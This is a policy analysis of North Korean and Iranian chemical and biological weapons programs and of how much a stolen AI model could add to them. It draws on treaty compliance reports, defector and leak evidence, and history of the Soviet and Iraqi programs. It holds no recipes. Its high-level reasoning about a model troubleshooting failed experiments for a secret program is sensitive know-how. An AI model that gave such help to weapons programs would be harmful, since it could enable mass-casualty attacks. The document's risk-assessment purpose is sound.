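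Politics may have played a part in the accusation against North Korea. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2019) noted that every country profile except Russia's was new in the 2019 edition of the State Department's compliance report. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, found little evidence in the 2020 edition for its charges and linked that edition's release to the Trump administration's withdrawal from arms control agreements. But the accusation is hard to dismiss as one president's policy, because the Biden administration also made it in 2024 and the second Trump administration repeated it in 2025.

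### The 2026 threat assessment and South Korea's defence papers

In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard told the Senate that North Korea had biological and chemical weapons capabilities that it could use in a war or a covert attack, according to The Asia Business Daily (2026). The next day, before the House Intelligence Committee, she referred only to its "weapons of mass destruction" (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). The written threat assessment she was presenting concentrates on nuclear-capable weapons, according to Davenport's *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks* (2026). Neither hearing produced public detail about the biological program, so the 2025 compliance report is still the fullest American statement on it.

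South Korea once made bolder claims than the United States. In 1997 its defence ministry wrote that North Korea had several facilities for producing biological weapons, and in 1998 it wrote that the North had completed "live experiments" by the late 1980s. A 2001 ministry handbook included a map of six research sites and three production sites but didn't identify them.

According to the Stimson Center, the ministry's defence papers since 2006 have not mentioned facilities or stocks, and refer only to agents that North Korea can produce or may be able to produce. The change may reflect doubts about the earlier claims or a decision to protect sources. Nobody publicly announced at the time that the sites had closed.

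The figure of 2,500 to 5,000 tons, which sometimes appears in discussions of biological weapons, cannot be used to estimate the size of any biological stockpile. The ministry's 2001 white paper gave it as a combined total for chemical and biological weapons, but its handbook of the same year gave it for chemical weapons alone. DW still reports the same range as an estimate of the chemical stockpile.

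### The gene-editing claim

The State Department says North Korea can use CRISPR, a technique for changing genes at a chosen place, and cites reports by the country's State Academy of Sciences "and other sources". Laboratories around the world have used CRISPR since the early 2010s, mostly for basic research, medicine and agriculture.

The academy belongs to a government that likes to advertise scientific success, so its reports are weak evidence on their own. The unnamed "other sources" might include intelligence that confirms them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, is more cautious. It lists North Korea as "suspected" of using CRISPR and describes assessments of the country's biological weapons capabilities and intentions as speculative and widely varying.

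A genuine published experiment would still establish that at least one laboratory had the materials and somebody who could carry out the procedure. It would not show whether that person knew which genetic changes would matter for a weapon, whether the laboratory could repeat the work reliably, or whether anybody had tried to turn the result into a weapon. The State Department did not say what organisms North Korean scientists had edited. Gene editing is also a poor measure of general weapons skill, because states made weapons from natural pathogens decades before gene editing existed.

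In July 2025, American, Japanese and South Korean specialists agreed that North Korea "may" pursue threats such as synthetic biology in the near future, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Northeast Asia Biological Chemical and Security Roundtable* (2025). More than a year earlier, the State Department had first stated without qualification that North Korea could edit genes. Both statements can be true, since a country can have a technique and not yet apply it to weapons. But the specialists described engineered weapons as something to watch for, and did not claim that North Korea already had them.

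The CRISPR claim therefore probably means that North Korea has at least some competent molecular biologists. It is little help in determining whether their skill is closer to that of a new PhD or a world-class specialist, and that difference matters for judging what a model could add.

### What the open sources add

Defectors could in principle describe what satellites can't, such as who works in a laboratory and what they have achieved. In 2013 the Pentagon attributed allegations of a North Korean biological weapons program to defectors' accounts in open sources. The Stimson Center warned that defectors' motives and credibility are often unclear. Secret programs also tend to divide up their work, so even an honest defector may have known about only one part.

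Such evidence is easy to overinterpret. A 2020 US Army publication mentioned a North Korean soldier who had defected and was found to have been vaccinated against anthrax. The vaccination does not by itself show that the army was preparing to use anthrax as a weapon, because North Korea follows the old Soviet bloc's vaccination policy, and the United States vaccinates its own troops in South Korea against anthrax for defensive reasons.

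The best-known pictures come from June 2015, when North Korean state television showed Kim Jong Un touring the Pyongyang Bio-technical Institute, which officially makes biological pesticides. The analyst Melissa Hanham argued on the website 38 North that the plant could produce biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programs, addressed the question in her 2017 article *Potemkin or real?*, arguing that the staff of such a program must adapt from industrial to military work, which takes scientific expertise and a stable workplace with steady funding.

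They were largely answering different questions. Hanham's case rested on the equipment, which did look modern, and the pictures are fairly good evidence that North Korea had obtained it. They are nearly useless for judging the staff, because a propaganda film shows only what its makers want seen. The plant might also make only pesticide. It would be odd for North Korea to broadcast pictures of a secret weapons factory unless it wanted its enemies to wonder whether it had one.

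Satellite imagery shows much less about biological weapons than about nuclear ones. In March 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a new building at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex was about the size of a known uranium enrichment plant, and that workers were probably fitting out the interior. Biological work needs no reactor or large centrifuge hall. It can take place in an ordinary building that looks the same from above whether the people inside are making vaccines or weapons. Analysts with good images of all nine sites on South Korea's 2001 map would still need other evidence of what went on inside.

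Purchases are somewhat more useful as evidence because they show what North Korea lacks. The CIA reported in 2004 that North Korea had acquired biological equipment with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department wrote in 2025 that it was still buying such equipment and materials abroad. Neither published a list of the purchases. The specialists at Sandia's roundtable recommended tighter sanctions on this equipment to limit North Korea's ability to develop new agents, which implies they thought the country still depended on imports. Cost is probably not the main obstacle to buying the equipment, since US intelligence reported in 2026 that North Korea's foreign earnings were at their highest since 2018.

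Scientific publications allow a more systematic approach. Project Anthracite, a recent study of North Korea's chemical weapons capacity, reviewed more than 30,000 patents and journal articles, according to a summary by ThreatCluster. It found that the country has the industrial ability to make several nerve agents, but did not confirm that it is making them. A similar study of biology could identify North Korea's strongest laboratories and show which subjects they avoid. It could not confirm weapons work either, because scientists do not publish it, and it would probably also miss the best scientists if the military had hired them.

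*The Known and the Unknown*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, reviewed the public evidence in October 2017. Since then the US government has again accused North Korea of violating a treaty, added the claim about CRISPR, and explained what it means by a program. These additions make it more likely that North Korea has some kind of program, but they add nothing to public knowledge of what its staff can do.

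### Signs of limits

Several facts suggest a limited program. The State Department and the CIA both described North Korea's biotechnology as rudimentary in the early 2000s. North Korean scientists train in a closed country and struggle to get equipment. No government has publicly confirmed that North Korea has tested a biological weapon or put one into service. The State Department has said publicly only that it may have done so.

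North Korea's failure to produce a Covid-19 vaccine suggests that it finds it hard to turn laboratory work into large-scale production. It announced in July 2020 that it was developing a vaccine, but it still had no national vaccination campaign when it acknowledged its first outbreak in May 2022. This was partly a political choice, since the government had turned down foreign vaccines. But a country with strong applied biology would have had every reason to produce its own.

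None of this is conclusive. The "rudimentary" assessment is more than 20 years old, and China's progress since then shows how much a country can advance in biology over that time. A government can also give a small military laboratory resources that its hospitals lack. North Korea is also less isolated than it looks, because its scientists work with foreigners on subjects with military uses.

Russia may now offer more help. Its 2024 partnership treaty with North Korea provides for joint research in biology and artificial intelligence, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The treaty describes this cooperation as peaceful, and there is no public evidence that Russia has helped North Korea with biological weapons. If it did, a stolen model would add less, because North Korea could consult experienced people.

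Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to declare their biological activities every year. North Korea submitted a blank declaration in 1990 and has sent nothing since. This is weak evidence of a weapons program, because only a little over 110 of the convention's 186 members submitted a declaration in 2024, and most of those that didn't are not under suspicion.

### The case for hidden strength

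Andrew Weber, a Pentagon official in the Obama administration, has made the best-known case that North Korea's biological weapons program is advanced. He told *Politico* in 2020 that new intelligence had confirmed this in about 2010, and had also confirmed that South Korea and US forces there were vulnerable to a covert attack. He had access to secret information that his critics lack. According to a study hosted by the Asan Institute in Seoul, biological weapons have long been part of North Korean strategy, and the country pursued chemical and biological weapons after the Soviet Union refused it nuclear ones.

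Weber's account is hard to reconcile with what the government published. The State Department stopped accusing North Korea of a violation in 2010, the year the new intelligence supposedly arrived, and in 2016 it left the country out of its public report for lack of information. Secrecy might explain this, since the government has restricted access to such intelligence more tightly after its failure over Iraq, and the department may not have been free to use it in public. The department did warn in its 2014 report that North Korea might still be willing to use biological weapons, according to NK News (2014).

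Official actions give some support to both sides. From 2011 to 2016, the American and South Korean militaries held joint exercises on responding to a biological attack or outbreak. Weber says the 2010 intelligence prompted them, while South Korean participants pointed to Ebola and MERS, a respiratory disease. The United States vaccinated its troops in South Korea against anthrax and smallpox, but said in 2004 that this was because more vaccine had become available.

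South Korea, which would suffer most from an attack, had not vaccinated its soldiers against either disease by 2020. In late 2017 it had 1,350 doses of anthrax vaccine for a population of about 51 million. The small stock may be a sign that the government did not believe its own claims of the 1990s, but Seth Carus, an American specialist in biological weapons, has suggested that the slow response had more to do with culture and bureaucracy than with any judgment about the threat.

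American intelligence has a mixed record on other countries' biological programs, so that record doesn't settle which side to believe. Inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 war found the offensive biological program that American agencies had described. In the early 2000s, the same agencies wrongly attributed such programs to Iraq and Libya. North Korea is at least as hard to observe as either country was.

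Weber's supporters can explain any lack of evidence as successful secrecy, so it can't count in their favour. It counts only slightly against them, because a strong program would also try to hide. But a large program would probably leave more traces than a small one, through its staff, purchases and accidents. After three decades of close attention, the few public traces fit a modest program somewhat better than a large one.

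### Whether the expertise is weak

The claim that North Korea has weak biological weapons expertise is unproven. The US finding contradicts only an extreme version of it, that the country has no real program and no one trained in modern biology. The argument about stolen weights depends on a more moderate version, that North Korea's specialists fall well short of the best in the world, and the State Department has not publicly taken a position on that.

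The second version is more likely true than not, but the reasons for believing it are indirect. Most are based on North Korea being poor and cut off from foreign science. The same reasoning would have predicted that it could not build nuclear weapons or missiles able to reach the whole United States, and it has built both. Those programs received decades of money and political attention, and the leadership displays the results in parades. There is no public sign that biology has had the same priority, but the Stimson Center thought outsiders would be unlikely to find out if it had, unless they had reliable sources inside the country.

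The argument also depends on how weak North Korea's expertise is. If Weber is right, the country belongs nearer to the states with advanced programs, and the argument loses its clearest example. If North Korea has little more than a few research laboratories, it could learn a great deal from a model but may lack the staff and equipment to act on the advice. The argument is strongest if the country has an intermediate program, with supportive leaders, working laboratories and competent biologists who have no top specialist to consult. The State Department's finding fits such a program at least as well as an advanced one, so people can accept the finding and still worry about stolen weights.

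Such a program could also release a pathogen by accident. The specialists at Sandia's roundtable warned that outsiders know too little about safety in North Korean laboratories to judge that risk. An AI model might help a moderately skilled team attempt more ambitious work but might not make the team more careful, and an outbreak from its laboratory could spread well beyond North Korea.

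## Treaty records and allegations on Iran's chemical and biological work

Iran probably has more of the relevant expertise than North Korea, at least in chemistry. It has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections. Its accusers have published some of their evidence, and Iran has responded publicly. Much less is known about its biological work than about its chemical work.

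### The war with Iraq and what Iran declared

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranian soldiers and civilians during the 1980–1988 war, killing thousands. Hadi Farajvand, Iran's representative at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the chemical treaty's inspectorate, says an attack on the town of Sardasht in June 1987 killed more than 100 civilians and injured over 8,000 (*Statement by Ambassador Hadi Farajvand*, 2025).

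Iran responded by starting its own chemical weapons program. FDD's *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank that favours further strikes on Iran, collects the declassified American assessments. According to these assessments, the program began in 1983 and Iran first used chemical weapons against Iraqi troops in 1987. However, a UN investigation could not establish that Iran had used them. In 1993 the director of central intelligence estimated that Iran had made at least several hundred tons of chemical agents, and possibly 2,000 tons.

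Iran ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in November 1997 and submitted its first declarations to the OPCW in 1998 and 1999, listing no weapons or stocks of agents, according to an American report on Iran Watch. The declarations are confidential, but FDD says Iran reportedly admitted only to a limited past ability to produce chemical weapons. Iran may have had no stocks to declare because it had used or destroyed them before joining, but there is no public proof that it did.

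### The American finding on chemical weapons

The United States first certified in November 2018 that Iran was breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention. The US State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) gives four reasons.

1. Iran did not declare chemical weapons that it gave to Libya for a war against Chad. Libya told the OPCW in 2011 that it had such weapons, so their existence is well established, but the claim that Iran made them comes from American assessments.

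2. Iran has not declared all its riot control agents. These are chemicals such as tear gas, which the treaty allows police to use but bans as a method of warfare. Some of the evidence is Iran's own advertising, because a defence company called the Shahid Meisami Group promoted products containing an undeclared agent at arms fairs.

3. Iran's declaration of its former production plants is incomplete. The American ambassador said in 2018 that it left out a plant for filling aerial bombs, according to The Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018).

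4. Iran is pursuing pharmaceutical-based agents for offensive purposes. These are chemicals derived from drugs, such as opioids or sedatives, and adapted to incapacitate or kill.

Only the fourth item on the State Department's list describes new weapons work, and it is the most recent addition. In the 2019 edition, the department still listed it as a "serious concern" alongside the other three. By July 2025, the American ambassador to the OPCW described an "active chemical weapons program" (Shampaine, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Nicole Shampaine*).

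American claims about stockpiles have been less consistent. The State Department alleged an undeclared stockpile in 2003, and US intelligence judged in 2006 that Iran had a small secret one. In 2007 US intelligence referred only to an ability to produce agents when needed. A 2018 finding mentioned a stockpile again, but the lists of violations in 2019 and 2024 did not. FDD describes the American assessments as consistent, although the quotations in its memo show these changes.

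The finding is also one government's judgment. In February 2026, FDD was still urging Washington to seek a formal OPCW finding against Iran, which would need the support of two-thirds of the 41-member Executive Council. Iran has a seat on that council, and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said in a 2025 post on X that its latest election was unanimous. No OPCW member state has ever used its right to demand an inspection of a suspicious site. According to FDD, this is because governments fear a refusal or a retaliatory demand to inspect their own sites. The lack of an OPCW finding is therefore weak evidence that Iran has complied.

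### Drugs as weapons

In 2002 Russian forces used a derivative of the opioid fentanyl to end a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre. It killed some 130 civilians as well as the hostage-takers. According to the State Department, Iranian academic papers later cited possible weapons uses of such drugs. The department's early concerns were based partly on Iranian publications.

The department says two universities under military control, Imam Hossein and Malek Ashtar, have researched incapacitating chemicals since 2005. In 2014 Imam Hossein's chemistry department tried to buy a large amount of a sedative from Chinese exporters. Neither proves much alone, because a country that has suffered chemical attacks has good reason to study these chemicals for defence, and sedatives are ordinary medicines. The order was suspicious mainly because it came from a chemistry department, which doesn't treat patients.

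Leaked documents are stronger evidence. In September 2023 a group calling itself Lab Dookhtegan, which says it opposes Iran's state hackers, posted confidential papers about an Iranian military university's work on grenades containing an anaesthetic. The State Department says the papers describe the production and testing of prototypes. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) reports that in March 2024 the American representative at the OPCW said Iran had "developed and filled weapons" with such agents. The leakers are anonymous and wanted to embarrass Iran, and no international body appears to have authenticated the papers. The United States has accepted them and may have secret intelligence that supports them, but testing prototypes falls far short of having a stockpile.

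The American sanctions add little independent evidence, because the government that imposed them also made the treaty findings, probably from much the same intelligence. The United States sanctioned the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, a military body known as SPND, in 2014. It added the Shahid Meisami Group, which is part of SPND, in 2020 and a smaller research company in 2024.

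Israel's accusations go further. Wax (2025), an Israeli diplomat, told the OPCW in *Statement by Mr. Yaron Wax* that Iran "now appears to have produced fentanyl-based munitions". He added that Israel had grounds to believe Iran had given them to allied groups, which might already have used them in Iraq and Syria. He referred to intelligence, reports and pictures, but his published statement included none of them. The American statement at the same meeting did not mention any transfers.

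Iran denies the accusations. In another *Statement by Ambassador Hadi Farajvand*, from October 2025, its representative said that the Shahid Meisami Group makes chemical defence equipment "in full compliance" with the treaty. He said the group's products include antidotes and decontamination materials, and that it exports some products to other treaty members. Even if this is true, it doesn't settle the matter, because a company that makes antidotes also has to understand the chemicals they work against.

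The treaty permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, so a government could argue that a sedative spray was police equipment. In November 2021 the treaty's members decided that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision rules out that argument but does not restrict the drugs' medical use. Iran, Russia, China and Syria were the main opponents, and argued that each country could choose its own methods of law enforcement within the treaty. Iran's opposition suggests that it wanted to keep the option of using such sprays, though it may also have been siding with Russia and China against an American proposal.

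### Claims tied to the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel struck the Shahid Meisami complex in Karaj, Iran, in June 2025. Both countries confirm that the strike caused serious damage, but they disagree about what the complex made. Israel claims it produced fentanyl munitions, which no independent source has publicly confirmed. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Sixty-Seventh Meeting* (2025) confirms that Iran had not declared the site, so inspectors had no mandate to visit it. Iran says the treaty did not require a declaration.

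On 31 March 2026 an airstrike hit Tofigh Daru, a pharmaceutical company in Tehran. Israel said the company had knowingly supplied fentanyl to SPND for chemical weapons research, while Iran said it supplied only "hospital drugs", according to AP (2026). DW could not verify either account, but found that international registries list the company as a maker of ingredients for cancer drugs and anaesthetics. These listings do not rule out Israel's account, since a genuine drug company can also supply weapons researchers.

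Another strike hit the Pasteur Institute of Iran, the country's oldest public health research centre. The World Health Organization confirmed that the damage stopped the institute from providing health services (AFP, *WHO warns about 'multiple attacks on health' in Iran*, 2026). When Al-Monitor (2026) covered the strike, neither Israel nor the United States had claimed it. The strike is not evidence that the institute did weapons work.

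Lists of bombed sites can make the chemical program look larger than the evidence supports. FDD's *Israeli Strikes Target Iran's Chemical Weapons Program* (2026) includes Malek Ashtar University and three petrochemical sites. But Israel said it struck the university because of work on nuclear weapons components, according to Fabian's *IDF says it hit Tehran university site used to develop components*. FDD acknowledges that Israel linked two of the petrochemical sites mainly to missiles. Israel's military did say that an Iranian university housed a chemical weapons research site, JNS reported, but no independent source appears to have confirmed this.

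Claims that Iran has used such chemicals on its own people are also unconfirmed. Several groups and individuals allege that it used poisonous chemicals against protesters in January 2026. FDD's April brief links chemical agents to the unexplained illnesses of hundreds of Iranian schoolgirls in 2022 and 2023, although its February memo had said that no American or Israeli assessment pointed to chemical weapons as the cause.

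*Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, so better evidence may be slow to arrive.

### The weaker finding on biology

Iran has belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1973. In its 2025 compliance report, the U.S. State Department wrote that Iran's activities "raise concerns" and that Iran "has not abandoned its intention" to research biological agents and toxins for offensive purposes. The department alleges a violation by North Korea but does not accuse Iran outright of one. The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)-Related Materials in the Iran Conflict* obscures this difference by saying the State Department considers Iran out of compliance with both the biological and chemical weapons conventions.

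The department is mainly concerned about how quickly Iran could change course. It thinks Iran could use its public health and biodefence research to produce lethal agents if its leaders gave the order, but it does not know whether they have told anyone to maintain that ability. The assessment predates the 2026 war, in which the attackers killed Iran's Supreme Leader, according to Farajvand's March 2026 statement. The new leadership may make different decisions from the old one.

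The published evidence is thin. The department cites open reports that military universities have worked on bioregulators, natural substances that control bodily functions. It also mentions "sophisticated toxin research" and an ability to produce on demand. Since 2011 Iran has submitted only two of the convention's yearly declarations, in 2016 and 2021, and both were incomplete. The department says it struggles to distinguish some of Iran's permitted research from work the convention would ban.

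*Deprived of Nukes, Iran Will Likely Ramp Up Its Chemical and Biological* (2026), from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, predicts that Iran will turn to these weapons now that its nuclear program is badly damaged. This is plausible, but it is a forecast of what Iran will want, and the State Department has not publicly said that Iran already has biological weapons.

### What a stolen model could add

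Iran has considerable expertise in chemistry. The OPCW has designated one of its laboratories to analyse both environmental and biomedical samples, which requires passing difficult tests. Iran also has a declared laboratory that can make very small amounts of the most tightly controlled chemicals under OPCW verification, and companies that produce anaesthetic ingredients commercially.

Iran used to depend more on foreign help. In 1988, US intelligence called foreign assistance "pivotal" to Iran's chemical program, and as late as 2004 it reported that Iran was seeking training and expertise abroad to help it produce nerve agents. A capable model might have provided some of that training and expertise. The more recent accusations mostly concern Iranian researchers' own work and their attempts to buy materials, which a model cannot supply.

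A stolen model would probably add little to Iran's work on drug-based weapons, whether or not the American accusation is true. If it is true, Iran's chemists could already fill such weapons without a model. If it is false, Iran has people with much of the necessary knowledge but has chosen not to use it that way, so it lacks the intent. A model that helped skilled chemists design something new would be an exception, but Iran would then be a concern for the same reason as Russia.

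Iran's biological expertise is harder to judge. Before the strike, the Pasteur Institute had 13 national reference laboratories, 23 research departments and 110 faculty members, according to Radio Zamaneh. It was a longstanding member of the international Pasteur Network (2026). Iran therefore has many trained biologists, with more open links to foreign science than North Korea's biologists are known to have. But weapons work differs from diagnosing infections and making vaccines, and no public evidence shows that Iranian scientists have experience of it.

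The American concerns about toxins and bioregulators involve a field close to chemistry, where Iran is already strong. They are much less informative about contagious pathogens, which could do the most harm. If Iran lacks weapons expertise anywhere, it is probably with these pathogens, and a stolen model could add the most there. The model might also help a small team act quickly on a sudden order.

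The war may have increased what Iran could gain from a stolen model. Iran says the 2025 attacks killed scientists, and the 2026 strikes damaged universities and laboratories. A model could replace some of the lost knowledge, but a team would still need a laboratory. If Iran rebuilds its laboratories faster than it can train new specialists, it will become more like the states that would gain most from stealing a model.

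## What held back earlier state biological weapons programs

Iraq and the Soviet Union ran secret biological weapons programs that achieved less than their leaders wanted. Scholars who interviewed former staff mostly blame poor management and a shortage of practical skill, more than a lack of information or money. If they are right, a stolen model could supply only part of what a weak program lacks, though that part might save North Korea years.

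### Skills that people can't write down

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive and rarely produces the expected results, however much a government invests. The book compares the programs of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

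She thinks the real barrier to making biological weapons is knowledge, above all tacit knowledge. She also thinks governments overrate the threat from these weapons because they assume biological weapons work like nuclear ones. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to get. Most equipment for biological work has civilian uses and is on general sale, so biological weapons look easy to make.

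Some tacit knowledge could be put into words, but the people who have it often don't notice that they are doing anything special. Other tacit knowledge is too complex or instinctive for anyone to explain. People learn both kinds mainly by working beside someone who has the knowledge, usually for months.

In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one technique from a published virus experiment. He mastered it there but couldn't make it work back in Belgium, perhaps because the water was different. Living organisms react to small changes like this, and skill with one organism helps little with another, so a team that switches organisms may have to start learning again.

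A program also has to get each skill to the people who need it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's earlier article *Barriers to Bioweapons* found that secret programs are particularly bad at this, because they keep their scientists apart to avoid detection. A scientist with a problem may not know that someone in the next building has solved it.

Kathleen Vogel, who worked with her on the interviews, studied how American analysts judge such programs. According to a write-up of a 2013 talk by Patel, Vogel argued that analysts concentrate on written knowledge and forget tacit knowledge. Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* also called how weapons skills spread from one country to another "poorly understood".

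### The Soviet and Iraqi programs

The Soviet program began in 1928 and lasted until at least 1992. According to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, it employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 facilities and recruited from the country's best universities. But politics and secrecy held it back. Stalin's purges killed many of the early military biologists, and the state's support for Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, set Soviet biology back by decades. Later recruits worked under four levels of security clearance and were ordered not to talk to people in the laboratory next door.

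Scholars disagree about how much the Soviet program achieved. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that by the 1960s it had got only about as far as the American program, despite starting 20 years earlier, and that its enormous expansion after 1972 produced no weapon based on a genetically engineered organism. Smithson, who has interviewed more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists, says they engineered organisms with new properties and built a huge production capacity. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an achievement, since an organism that works as designed in a laboratory is still far from being a weapon. Smithson also relies partly on defectors, and US agencies thought the most senior of them exaggerated the quantities involved.

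The most useful Soviet evidence for judging how much AI advice would help a weapons program comes from Vector, an institute founded in the 1970s. Its first staff included leading virologists with no weapons experience. Even with training from experienced weapons scientists at another institute, they needed about five years to learn the work, according to Hear This Idea. American veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that their own program, which started with no such teachers, took about two decades to learn enough.

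The comparison is rough because the Americans started earlier, with older tools, and both figures depend on people's memories of when they felt competent. Still, it is the closest this history comes to measuring how much expert help speeds up good biologists who are new to weapons. The help may have saved more than ten years, but the biologists still needed the five years of practice.

Iraq's program, which restarted in 1983 after an earlier effort faltered, was much smaller. Smithson estimates that about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians worked on it. In the 1970s Iraq attracted top graduates with offers of study abroad, but by the mid-1980s loyalty to the ruling Ba'ath Party counted for more than grades or technical skill. Scientists competed for favour by pitching projects to officials who may not have understood them.

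In 1990 Iraq rushed to prepare weapons for the coming war and filled about 180 bombs and missile warheads. Smithson thinks they would probably have worked very badly. UN inspectors later concluded that Iraq was still years from solving the delivery problem.

A lack of tacit knowledge doesn't fully explain Iraq's failure. The program also had few people, struggled to import equipment, and ran for only about eight years before the 1991 war interrupted it. If Vector's virologists needed five years with good teachers, eight years with little outside help was probably too short even for a well-managed team.

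### Objections from other scholars

*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) collected four reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book and her reply. The reviewers mostly agreed with her, but the political scientist Jacques Hymans raised two problems that matter for North Korea.

He asked how the Soviet program had achieved anything if its management was as bad as she said. He suggested that the program was so large and scattered that scientists could escape Moscow's interference, whereas Iraq's few scientists could not escape Saddam Hussein's. She replied that Soviet scientists were far from free, and that some facility directors and politicians had overcome the system's defects locally. On either account, a repressive state can get results if it protects its scientists from its worst practices.

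Hymans also complained that the book never makes clear what counts as a successful program, so readers can't tell how far the barriers would stop a state from getting weapons. He thought the American and Soviet cases implied that battlefield weapons are harder to make than weapons of mass death, because armies want precise targeting and safety for their own troops. A state that only wanted to kill many people could do without these, so the history of military programs may make its task look harder than it is. He pointed to the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, which he thought might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she counts a program as successful once it has a weapon able to cause mass casualties, a standard that the United States and the Soviet Union met and Iraq did not. She said the leak was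 an accident, not the use of a weapon. That is right by her definition, but it offers little reassurance about a covert attack or an accidental release.

### Whether newer tools lower the barrier

Many officials and security specialists think technology is weakening the barrier. Daniel Gerstein, a former US homeland security official, wrote in 2015 that the spread of biotechnology had left the world "one rogue microbiologist away" from a potentially devastating attack.

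The evidence for this view is that work that once needed rare skill has become routine. Since the 1980s, scientists have been able to copy genetic material in quantity. Synthetic biology has automated much of the construction of DNA and begun to standardise its parts. CRISPR, introduced in 2012, made gene editing faster and more precise. If the State Department is right that North Korea can use CRISPR, even a poor and closed country needed little more than a decade to learn how. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, asked which skills the new tools would still require and which they would make unnecessary, but she did not claim that CRISPR had refuted the book.

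Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools remove some problems and create others. One of her former students studied the PCR machine, a standard tool in biology laboratories that copies DNA, and found that it automated only one step. Scientists who buy ready-made kits still go online to ask colleagues why the kits don't work, and a colleague's fix often fails in their own laboratory.

This example also supports the other side. Good language models are suited to answering questions about failed experiments, and those online discussions are part of what they learn from. A model can also suggest further explanations, at any hour, when the first one fails. That wouldn't give anyone manual skill, but it could shorten the time a competent biologist spends repeating the same mistake.

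She doubts that AI changes much. Her interviewer asked about an assistant that could look at a dish of cells and tell whether they were healthy, and she didn't think a machine could capture that sort of judgement. She also discussed an experiment in which a drug-design program listed tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules, and objected that nobody had shown they could be made. The interview seems to date from about 2023, so she was judging much weaker models than those of 2026. Her objection to the list still holds for any model, since designing a molecule doesn't show that anyone can make it. Her doubt about the assistant is a prediction that later trials of AI help can test.

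*Bioweapons proliferation*, a journal article, warns both sides that existing ideas about tacit knowledge are not good enough to assess the threat. If nobody can say in advance which skills are tacit, the claim that "a model can't teach tacit knowledge" is true by definition and predicts very little.

Newer tools have helped most with the early stages of a weapons program, such as studying and altering organisms. Iraq's weapons failed at a much later stage, where a tool that makes laboratory biology easier doesn't necessarily help.

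### What advice could and could not fix

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs for a nuclear weapon besides the will to build one, including materials, several kinds of specialist, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a large project. A model could do some of the specialists' work, but it can't replace a processing plant. The table sorts the needs of a biological program in the same way, and its last column is a judgement based on the historical cases.

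| What the program needs | What happened in earlier programs | How much a model could help |
|---|---|---|
| A grasp of the literature and a plan | Iraq's team began by surveying published work | A lot, though less if free models do this well |
| Someone to ask when work fails | Vector's staff learned from experienced colleagues | Probably a good deal, if staff describe the problem accurately |
| Trained hands | The Belgian researcher lost his results when he went home | A little, by making practice more efficient |
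| Equipment and materials | Iraq depended on foreign suppliers | Very little |
| Honest reports to leaders | Soviet scientists faked results | Almost none |

The help with troubleshooting could be unusually valuable to a secret program. Leaders keep their scientists apart to prevent leaks, which leaves the scientists with nobody to consult. This is one of the main drawbacks of secrecy, and a copy of a model on an isolated computer would reduce it by giving each group a source of advice without letting anyone else into the secret. The model could draw only on its training data and what the group told it, so it couldn't pass on another group's discoveries.

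Dishonesty is harder to fix. A scientist who is afraid to report a failure to his director may be just as afraid to type it into a computer the security service can read. If he enters false results, he will get advice on the wrong problem. A leader could ask a model whether a progress report looked plausible, but the model's answer would be based on the same false report.

Expert advice can solve only some of a weapons program's problems. A hypothetical program might need ten years and spend four of them on questions that a good specialist could have answered at once. A perfect adviser would cut the total to six years. If the program would never have found the answers on its own, the adviser would make a weapon possible, provided the leadership could also supply the equipment, staff and patience.

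### North Korea's nuclear program

North Korea has many of the features that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley associates with failed programs, including extreme secrecy, political control of science and fear of punishment. Hymans wrote that the states that most want weapons of mass destruction are the least likely to succeed, because they abuse scientific norms. The best reason to doubt that this rule applies to North Korea is that it has built nuclear weapons.

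North Korea built its nuclear weapons with a great deal of foreign knowledge. The Soviet Union trained North Korean nuclear scientists from the 1950s and supplied a research reactor in the 1960s. North Korea later built a larger reactor that resembled an old British design, and it obtained centrifuge technology for enriching uranium from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. In 2010 it showed visiting American specialists a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges.

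Libya bought from the same network, but inspectors found its centrifuge equipment still in the delivery crates because it had nobody who knew how to use it and couldn't make the missing parts, according to Hear This Idea. Iraq had also left German centrifuge technology in crates. Scholars call the ability to make use of outside help "absorptive capacity", and North Korea has far more of it than Libya or Iraq had. A stolen model is also outside help, and North Korea is more likely than most poor dictatorships to put it to use.

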